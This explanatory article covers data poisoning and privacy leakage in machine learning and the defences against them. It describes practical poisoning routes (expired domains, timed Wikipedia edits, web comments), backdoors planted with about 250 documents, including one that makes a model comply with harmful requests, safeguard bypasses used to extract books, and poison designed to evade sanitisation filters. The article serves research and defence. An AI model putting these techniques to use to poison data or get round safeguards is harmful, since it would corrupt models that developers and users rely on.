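# Architectural defences against training data poisoning and privacy leakage

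## How training data can corrupt a model and how a model can reveal it

Data poisoning and training data leakage are security problems that arise because a machine learning model takes its behaviour from data. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. In leakage, someone who can query or inspect a finished model learns about its training data. Both problems have grown with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their developers gather more text than anyone could read, and some of it is private.

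### How a model takes in its data

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In a language model, the function takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). During training, a program takes one batch of examples at a time and compares the model's predictions with the text that actually follows. It computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which is about 4.6 for a probability of 1 per cent and about 0.7 for 50 per cent. It then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

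Each example contributes its own gradient, so whoever writes an example has a small influence on the weights. Training also rewards copying. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the optimal solution to next-token prediction would be to memorise which token follows every stretch of text in the training set.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the same gradient updates on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Poisoned data can enter at either stage, and fine-tuning starts from weights that already carry any effects of poisoned pretraining data.

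### What a poisoner may want

Some attackers want to degrade a model as a whole. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists spam filters as an early target. The attacker sends spam padded with many words from ordinary messages. After training on this spam, the filter starts to reject legitimate mail and becomes useless. Developers usually notice this sort of attack because the model's overall accuracy falls.

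A less noticeable attack, targeted poisoning, aims to change the model's answers only on a few chosen inputs. An attacker who controls the training labels only has to insert some mislabelled examples. Many attackers don't have that control. For instance, anyone may submit a file to the platforms that feed malware detectors, but antivirus software assigns the label. Researchers have built "clean-label" attacks for such cases, which alter the content of the examples and leave the labels correct. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

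A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. BadNets, the first published backdoor attack (2017), used a small patch in an image as the trigger. For example, an attacker might paste a yellow square into the corner of some of the dog pictures used to train a cat-or-dog classifier, and label those pictures "cat". The square predicts their label better than the animal's shape does, so the gradient steps tie the square to the answer "cat". The finished classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly but labels a dog with a yellow square "cat". The usual measure of such an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears.

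A developer who tests the classifier on ordinary pictures sees nothing wrong, since none of them has the square. Besides access to the training data, the attacker needs someone to show the trigger to the finished model. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or a phrase. Some backdoors are also hard to remove. Vassilev and colleagues describe "latent" backdoors, designed to survive later fine-tuning of a network's last few layers on clean data.

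### What a model can give away

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular training examples. Extraction means recovering those examples by querying the model or inspecting its weights. Membership inference tries only to determine whether a given record was in the training data, but even that can be harmful if the data came from, for example, the patients of an HIV clinic.

A model's weights hold statistical relationships rather than records of its training text like those in a database. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that for some works these relationships are strong enough for the model to generate the work again. Memorisation is awkward to measure because a chatbot will repeat any sentence that its user supplies, and common phrases turn up by chance. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens,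 or roughly 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026).

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter test that compares the results with those for similar text the model never saw. They tried it on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, the model reproduced the next ten tokens about 24 per cent as often for unseen passages as for passages from its training set, so roughly a quarter of the apparent cases of memorisation at that length were false alarms. With 50-token passages from books, the same kind of comparison on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B supported claims of memorisation even for some passages with a probability near 10⁻²⁷. Nobody could extract such a passage by repeated sampling, so a model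 may have memorised a text even if it never prints it.

In an early landmark study from 2020, Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained on public web pages. They had it generate a large quantity of text and picked out 1,800 passages that looked suspiciously probable. More than 600 were word-for-word training text, and in the best configuration the share was 67 per cent. One passage gave a person's name, address, email address, telephone number and fax number. Some of the memorised strings had appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 leaked this text even though its training loss was only about 10 per cent below its loss on unseen text. Many people had assumed that only overfitted models leak, meaning models that do much better on their training data than on new data.

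Commercial systems now have safeguards against reproducing their training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these systems in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with a plain request. Gemini returned 76.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word, for $2.44, and Grok returned 70.3 per cent for $8.16. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused until the researchers bypassed its safeguards, then produced 95.8 per cent of the book for about $120. They also bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but it stopped at the end of the first chapter, having produced 4.0 per cent.

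These counts are conservative in that they include only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. But they are also best cases, because the researchers mostly chose books that they knew another model had memorised. Even so, most attempts yielded a tenth of a book or less. A novel from July 2025, too recent for any of the four models to have trained on, yielded nothing. Memorisation is also uneven in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, measured memorisation of 200 books and found that the amount memorised varied enormously with the model, its size and the book.

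Models can also reveal personal data from their training text. GPT-J-6B, an older open model, was trained on text that included emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. In the experiments in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header extracted an average of 374 distinct, genuine Enron email addresses per run.

Training a model to withhold memorised text can leave that text in its weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both before and after the fine-tuning that made it an assistant. The earlier version reproduced a good deal of the test books and the later one hardly any. Further fine-tuning on the novels of Haruki Murakami then brought most of the text back, though how much is uncertain. The paper also reports that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to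 85–90 per cent of some books. Cooper shows that this figure is unsound, because it counts matches of as few as five words and the prompts may themselves leak the wording. But Cooper accepts the longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine, and cites earlier experiments in which a fine-tuned ChatGPT produced stretches of *New York Times* articles.

Membership inference has had less success against language models. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known attacks on models of up to a billion parameters. It worked better than guessing, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. (The AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside one; guessing gives 0.5.)

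### Who the attacker may be

An outsider who writes web pages has the least access. This person has no contact with the developer and can only publish text, without knowing which pages will end up in the training set. A data supplier, who sells or donates a dataset, controls a larger share of the examples and often their labels.

Joint training creates two more positions for an attacker, participant and server operator. In federated learning, for example, phones or hospitals keep their data and send only model updates to a server. A dishonest participant doesn't need poisoned examples because it can send the server any update it likes. The server operator receives the updates and may try to work out from them what the participants' data contains. An operator who controls the training code can also tamper with the model directly.

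The last possible attacker is a user of the finished model. Most users can only send queries, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can examine every weight. Attackers usually carry out extraction and membership inference from this position. Someone who plants a backdoor must also use the finished model, directly or through someone else, to supply the trigger.

A defence against one of these people may do nothing to stop another. Cryptography can hide the training data from a server operator throughout training, but Vassilev and colleagues note that the trained model may still leak information to its users.

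### Differential privacy

Most of the defences above are supported only by experiments, so a better attack could defeat them. Differential privacy (DP), by contrast, sets a mathematical limit on how much the presence of one record can change the probability of any result of training. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006, and *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives a thorough introduction.

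Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible results. In the form that Gaboardi, in *Differential Privacy*, gives to the definition, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probability of any result with the record present is at most e^ε times its probability without the record, plus a small allowance δ. The same limit applies when the two datasets are swapped. Smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

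Suppose the record is an email containing Ana's telephone number, and a model trained without it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the number when asked. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, training with the email can multiply that probability by at most e¹, about 2.72, and then add δ, which gives a limit of about 2.73 in 10,000. With ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981 and the limit is close to 30 per cent, so the guarantee gives Ana little protection.

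The same inequality limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models on which an attacker's test returns "Ana's email was in the data". At ε = 1, any test that gives false alarms 1 per cent of the time can detect the email at most about 2.7 per cent of the time when it is in the data.

Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) list immunity to post-processing among the properties of DP. The guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with the model, unless they go back to the original data. It therefore covers clever prompts and fine-tuning on other people's novels. Training a model to refuse offers no such assurance. The DP guarantee is a property of the procedure M and cannot be confirmed from the finished weights, since a private procedure and an ordinary one could produce the same weights. For a neural network, the usual procedure clips each record's gradient and adds noise at every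 step, as Google did in training its language model VaultGemma.

Everything so far concerns one record, and what counts as a record, the privacy unit, is the developer's choice. If Ana's number appears in several emails and the unit is one email, the protection is weaker. To see how much weaker, remove the emails one at a time and apply the inequality at each step. For two datasets that differ in k records, the k factors of e^ε multiply and the allowances add up:

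Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(k × ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ × (e^(k × ε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 1 and five emails, the factor is about 148, so Ana's 1 in 10,000 chance could rise to at most 1.5 per cent. With ten emails, the factor is about 22,000, which puts the upper limit above 100 per cent, so the guarantee no longer provides a meaningful limit in her case.

The group rule also applies to poisoning. Let S be the set of models that obey a certain trigger, and let the k records be an attacker's. If clean data would almost never produce such a model, DP limits how probable the attacker can make one. Vassilev and colleagues list DP among the defences against targeted poisoning but warn that private models may be less accurate. The limit is useful only for small k or very small epsilon. Researchers have used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in language models, and for k = 250 and ε = 1 the factor e^250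 has 109 digits. To reduce it to 2.72, a developer would need an epsilon of 0.004 per document. A limit this loose does not prove that the attack would succeed, since clipping and noise may still hinder it, but the developer must then rely on experiments to find out.

### Where a defence can act

While collecting data, a developer can check where it came from, restrict who may change it, and remove examples that look out of place. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this filtering works better against an attacker who controls a large share of the data than against one who controls a small, well-disguised batch.

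During training, the developer can limit how much each record influences the model, as in differential privacy (DP). The developer can also split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine their predictions by vote, so that each poisoned record affects only one model. After training, the developer can search the model for a trigger, prune or retrain parts of the network, filter its output, or attempt unlearning, which aims to make the model behave as if certain data had never been used.

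An architectural defence is built into the way data is collected, divided or used in training, or into the design of the model. One example is a filter that removes suspicious documents before training. The term does not cover checks or repairs applied to a finished model, such as a filter that blocks suspicious answers.

A developer has to choose an architectural defence before training starts. The defence may reduce accuracy or add computing time, and a bad choice may mean training the model again. A repair to a finished model would be cheaper, and it would be the only option for the many organisations that download models they did not train. But some backdoors survive fine-tuning, and memorised books can reappear after it, so there is reason to doubt that repairs are sufficient. Must a defence be built into training, or can a developer add one to a finished model and still stop an attacker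 who knows it is there?

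## Poisoned web pages in language model pretraining

By 2023 researchers had written hundreds of papers on data poisoning, usually assuming that the attacker could already alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could get poisoned examples into a dataset that developers use, and found two ways to do so without contacting the developer.

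### Expired domains and timed edits

The first attack concerned image datasets such as LAION-400M, which covers about 400 million captioned pictures. Partly because of storage costs and copyright, the publisher of such a dataset distributes only a list of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures from the original sites. Whoever controls a site can therefore swap a picture after the publisher has listed it. Anyone can also buy a site's domain name if its owner lets it expire. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of the pictures in each dataset they priced, which is about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M.

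To test whether such a small share matters, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025 per cent of the total) and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time, and made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time. They also bought a few expired domains from each dataset and logged incoming requests without serving any pictures. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

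The second attack concerned Wikipedia, a common source of training text. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so developers use the snapshots it publishes twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps any vandalism present when the article is copied, and an attacker could predict that time to within about half an hour for most articles. From past edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English-language articles. Most of the other languages they checked were more exposed, up to a maximum of 25.3 per cent. These estimates ignore the rate limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone making so many edits.

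The researchers also searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains in this way. They found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement.

### What a hash can show

Carlini and colleagues proposed cryptographic hashes as a defence against swapped pictures. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. The publisher lists each picture with its hash. The developer's download tool computes the hash again and discards the picture if the two differ. Six datasets adopted this defence after the researchers warned their publishers, and the researchers built the check into the most popular download tool.

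The check also discards many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize and re-encode their pictures, which changes the hashes. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep many of these pictures, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that passes it.

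A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the publisher listed it, but not who made the file or whether it was harmless then. This matters most for language models, whose developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages. A hash could confirm that two developers had downloaded the same archive, but if a page was already poisoned when the crawler copied it, the hash would match the poisoned version. As Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody has an earlier, trusted copy of the web for comparison, and any decision about which domains to trust is "ad-hoc at best".

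For Wikipedia, they suggested changing the timing of snapshots. If the snapshot program visited articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer time an edit to a particular moment, and they estimated that about 89.5 per cent of articles would be safe from a malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Extending the window for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Neither change would stop an edit that looks correct to a human editor, and articles with few readers would remain easier targets.

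### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Earlier experiments on language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Because larger models train on more text, this assumption implies that poisoning them would take an unrealistic number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

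They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. For the two smallest sizes, the team also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran every combination three times.

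Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 50, the text has a perplexity of 50. They had each model continue 300 passages that were not in its training data, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because at that point the text was noticeably garbled.

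With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, and that this makes up for the extra clean text. Clean documents also don't contain the trigger, so they probably do little to counteract what the model has learned about it.

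The team then resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose intermediate versions are public, and planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, across poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers planted a backdoor in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that made it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the attack success rate above 80 per cent, whatever the size of the dataset.

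These backdoors faded under further training on clean data. In Pythia they faded slowly, at a rate that varied with how the team had spread the poison through the training batches. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, then training on 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

A smaller amount of targeted training also worked well. The team taught the models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and 2,000 reduced it to almost zero in Pythia. But the researchers knew what they had planted and chose examples that counteracted it. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples this way, although ordinary safety training would counteract some backdoors, such as one that makes a model comply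 with harmful requests.

The experiments by Souly and colleagues don't show that pretraining poison survives fine-tuning, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a study of whether poisoned web pages could make an AI agent take an action of the attacker's choosing, cites them as evidence that it does. Souly and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because they did not get a backdoor planted in pretraining to survive realistic fine-tuning. They describe the other evidence as inconclusive. An earlier study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived fine-tuning, while backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not.

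There are two more reasons for caution. Gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm, and nobody knows whether a more dangerous one, such as writing insecure code, would need more documents. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, so it is an extrapolation to say that the number of documents stays constant for larger models. Still, an attack that needs hundreds of documents is much more plausible than one that needs millions, and even 250 documents are too many for an ordinary DP guarantee to give a useful limit on their effect.

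### Comments as a route into training data

Souly and colleagues put their poison directly into the training set. An outsider would first have to get the poison through curation, where a developer turns web pages into training text. A crawler copies each page, an extraction program picks out the main text, and filters discard pages that look like junk or are in the wrong language. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the text in better prose.

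Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's website would end up in pretraining data. They studied comments because Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset, while Common Crawl supplies 97 per cent. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced the comments on archived pages with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the tools used to make Dolma 3.

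Of about 182,000 pages sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4 per cent had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the poisoned comments. The remaining pages then had to pass three sets of filters. Simple rules about matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8 per cent, the language filters let through 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality filter 47.1 per cent of what was left. Together the filters passed 5.5 per cent. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

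0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 per cent. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 of them (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)). But posting may be harder than the estimate assumes. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 23 per cent of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. The simulated comments also replaced real ones that had already passed any spam filter or moderator. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overestimated how many pages an attacker could reach, and that other developers' filters may behave differently.

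Another problem with the figure of 190,000 is that nobody has shown 250 short comments would be enough to poison a model. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50.

#### What curation removes

The filters removed most pages, but they were not detecting the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, not much more often than pages with poisoned ones. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but this hardly raised the pass rate. The filters evaluate a whole page, and a comment is usually a small part of it.

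Advertisements, by contrast, almost never reach the training data. Like comments, they let an outsider put content on many websites, but a web page normally contains only an empty slot and a program that fetches the advertisement when someone opens the page. Common Crawl saves the page without running the program. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million slots. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but inside frames that the browser isolates from the rest of the page. This isolation, which the advertising industry built for its own reasons, also protects training data. A few slots contained readable text, but no advertiser had written it.

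Rewriting removes some kinds of poison and leaves others. The researchers had GPT-4o mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in only 1.2 per cent of them, so a developer who rewrote all web text would probably defeat the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. For a backdoor meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7 per cent of pages, but the harmful answers survived in 70 per cent. Of the false or slanted claims in ordinary prose, 65.3 per cent survived, which is unsurprising because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve what a text claims.

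Searching for triggers wouldn't find every backdoor either. Souly and colleagues cite work by Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned to respond to a particular prompt that never appeared in its training text.

#### What later fine-tuning leaves

Graf and colleagues tested whether slanted claims would affect a model by training models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. The table gives the increase over an unpoisoned model, in percentage points, when poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens.

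| Model size (parameters) | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Pretraining left a similar bias at every size, but fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger models. The smallest kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the largest about 14 per cent. The poison in these runs was written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, the largest model showed no bias after fine-tuning. This is some evidence that later training can weaken poison even when it isn't designed to. However, these models are small by current standards, and the result may not hold for backdoors, whose triggers rarely if ever appear in clean fine-tuning data.

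The lowest poisoning rate tested in the experiment, 0.001 per cent, raised the largest model's preference by 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 points after it. That model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the poison was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At a success rate of 0.13 per cent, a rough estimate is that an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million random pages. Lower poisoning rates may also have an effect.

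Graf and colleagues suggest several changes to curation, all of which are architectural defences. Extraction programs could remove comments or filter them separately from the main text. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare successive copies of a page and treat newly added comments with suspicion.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Some activists are now trying to poison models. In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages, so that AI companies' crawlers would collect it. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported that it was unclear how many sites would join or whether AI companies could easily filter out the code, and gave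 no evidence that the project had affected any model.

A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, r/poison, also started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), misinformation groups once got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary draws on pages found when someone asks a question, so this doesn't show that the false story had entered a model's training data.

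Poisoned pretraining data is easy to confuse with false web pages that a chatbot finds through search, which training-time defences don't address. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, describes a journalist who published a web page with an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini and other chatbots were repeating it. Developers don't pretrain and release a new model in a day, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching the web.

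The largest known campaign that may be aimed at training data is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open language model, summarises the investigations. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more for language models than for human readers. In an audit of ten leading chatbots, about a third of the responses repeated the network's false stories. An audit of answers doesn't by itself show whether a chatbot learned a story in training or found it by searching.

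State-controlled text reaches training datasets. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles extracted from FineWeb, a training dataset built from Common Crawl. Most state media isn't an attempt at poisoning, though, and an article's presence in a dataset doesn't show how it affects a model.

The developers of TildeOpen excluded websites under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network. This simple provenance check works only for sources that someone has already identified. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar blocklist on 2,183 search results in nine languages. The blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because many were on mainstream websites. Language models that judged the text did better, but even the best made many mistakes. To catch poison on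 a trusted site, a developer has to examine the content, as detectors of poisoned samples do.

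## Phantom Transfer and the detection of poisoned samples

A detector of poisoned samples searches training data for items that differ from the rest. With the best-known detectors, the developer trains a network on the suspect data and compares how the network represents each sample, rather than comparing the pictures or texts themselves. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called activations. The activations of a late layer are a summary, or representation, of the input, and the network computes its answer from them.

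These detectors work only if the representations of poisoned samples are clearly different from those of clean samples with the same label. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, call this the latent separability assumption. They confirmed that it held for a wide range of published backdoor attacks, then designed attacks for which it failed.

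### Activation clustering

An attacker can poison a traffic sign classifier by adding pictures of stop signs with a sticky note to its training data and labelling them "speed limit". The trained network then answers "speed limit" for both these pictures and real speed limit signs, but for different reasons. A real sign has the features of a speed limit sign, while a poisoned picture has those of a stop sign and a sticky note. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that this difference should be visible in the network's activations.

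Their method takes the last hidden layer's activations for each sample with a given label, reduces them to ten numbers and divides the samples into two clusters. The clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so the developer needs a further test. The most reliable test in their experiments was to train a second network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the excluded samples. For example, if those samples are labelled as speed limit signs but the second network classifies them as stop signs more often than as speed limit signs, the cluster is probably poisoned. Comparing cluster sizes takes less computation. Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, while poisoned classes usually split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one.

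On handwritten digits, with 10 per cent of each class poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean samples with almost 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.6 per cent for clustering the raw pictures. It made no mistakes on the traffic signs or on film reviews, where the attack added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews and labelled them "negative". But these attacks used a lot of poisoned data. The traffic sign backdoor failed when 10 per cent or less of the class was poisoned.

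### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the clusters with a score for each sample. For each label, their algorithm subtracts the average representation from every sample's representation and finds the direction in which the results vary most. A sample's score is the square of its position along that direction. The algorithm removes the samples with the highest scores, and the developer trains a new network on the rest. The developer must guess the largest possible number of poisoned samples, because the algorithm removes one and a half times that many.

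Suppose each of five pictures labelled "cat" is represented by two numbers. The four clean ones are (1, 2), (1, 4), (2, 2) and (2, 4), and the fifth, a dog with a yellow square, is (9, 3). The average is (3, 3), and subtracting it gives (−2, −1), (−2, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (6, 0). The squares of the first numbers now add up to 46 and those of the second to 4. Since the two numbers are also uncorrelated, the direction of greatest variance is that of the first number. Each picture's score is therefore the square of its first number, which gives 4, 4, 1, 1 and 36, so the dog is removed first.

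Tran and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures with 5,000 training examples for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one label. In their main results, networks trained on this data gave the attacker's label to between 74 and 99.9 per cent of pictures with the trigger. After they removed the pictures the algorithm flagged and retrained the networks, the figure fell to between 0 and 8.3 per cent, close to that of networks trained on clean data. The algorithm failed on the raw pictures, where the trigger's signal is weaker. Training amplifies that signal because the trigger predicts the label so well.

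They also proved a condition under which the method must work. Let p be the share of poison among the samples with one label, let μ_clean and μ_poison be the average representations of the two groups, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / p

If this condition holds, some cut-off along the direction of greatest variance leaves less than a share p of each group on the wrong side. The two groups' averages must be about 11σ apart with 5 per cent poison, and about 77σ apart with 0.1 per cent. The method may still work when the groups are closer, but the formula shows why small amounts of poison are harder to find.

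### SPECTRE

Clean pictures with the same label also differ from one another, sometimes most in a direction unrelated to the poison. If the clean representations in the example were instead (0, 1), (20, 1), (4, 3) and (16, 3), and the poisoned one were (10, 12), the average would be (10, 4) and the first number would vary most. The scores would be 100, 100, 36, 36 and 0, so the algorithm would remove clean pictures and keep the poisoned picture of the dog.

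*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solved this problem by rescaling the representations until clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the example, the clean pictures average (10, 2), with standard deviations of about 8.2 and 1. The dog matches the clean average on the first number but is 10 standard deviations above it on the second, so it stands out after rescaling. Because the developer doesn't know in practice which samples are clean, SPECTRE estimates their average and spread with robust statistics, methods whose results change little when a small share of the data is bad. Its outlier score also combines several directions, since poison with varied triggers may not lie along a single one.

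In their tests on CIFAR-10, the trigger was one coloured pixel. With 500 poisoned pictures, spectral signatures reduced the attack success rate from 94 to 0.4 per cent. With 250, the rate stayed at about 88 per cent. With 125, the method removed clean pictures and raised the rate from 63 to 83 per cent. SPECTRE reduced the rate to 0.1 per cent or less in all three cases. It also reduced the rate to zero for an attack with three different pixels. With 500 poisoned pictures, spectral signatures and a version of activation clustering both left the success rate of that attack above 95 per cent.

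### Poison designed to pass a detector

Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that there was "no obvious way to circumvent the defense", though they called for further work. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed how an attacker could evade five simpler filters. These filters remove samples that are far from the average of their class, far from their nearest neighbours, or abnormal by some other measure.

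They placed poisoned samples close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. They also treated the filter's rules as constraints and calculated the most damaging samples that satisfied them. With 3 per cent poison, the error rate of a spam classifier rose from 3 to 24 per cent, and that of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent. All the older attacks they tried failed against the same filters, because those attacks had been designed without taking filters into account.

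These classifiers were linear, much simpler than neural networks, and the attacks aimed to cause errors in general rather than to plant a backdoor. The attacker also knew the clean data, the test data and the defender's whole procedure. Koh and colleagues justify this generous assumption by arguing that a defence should hold even against such an attacker.

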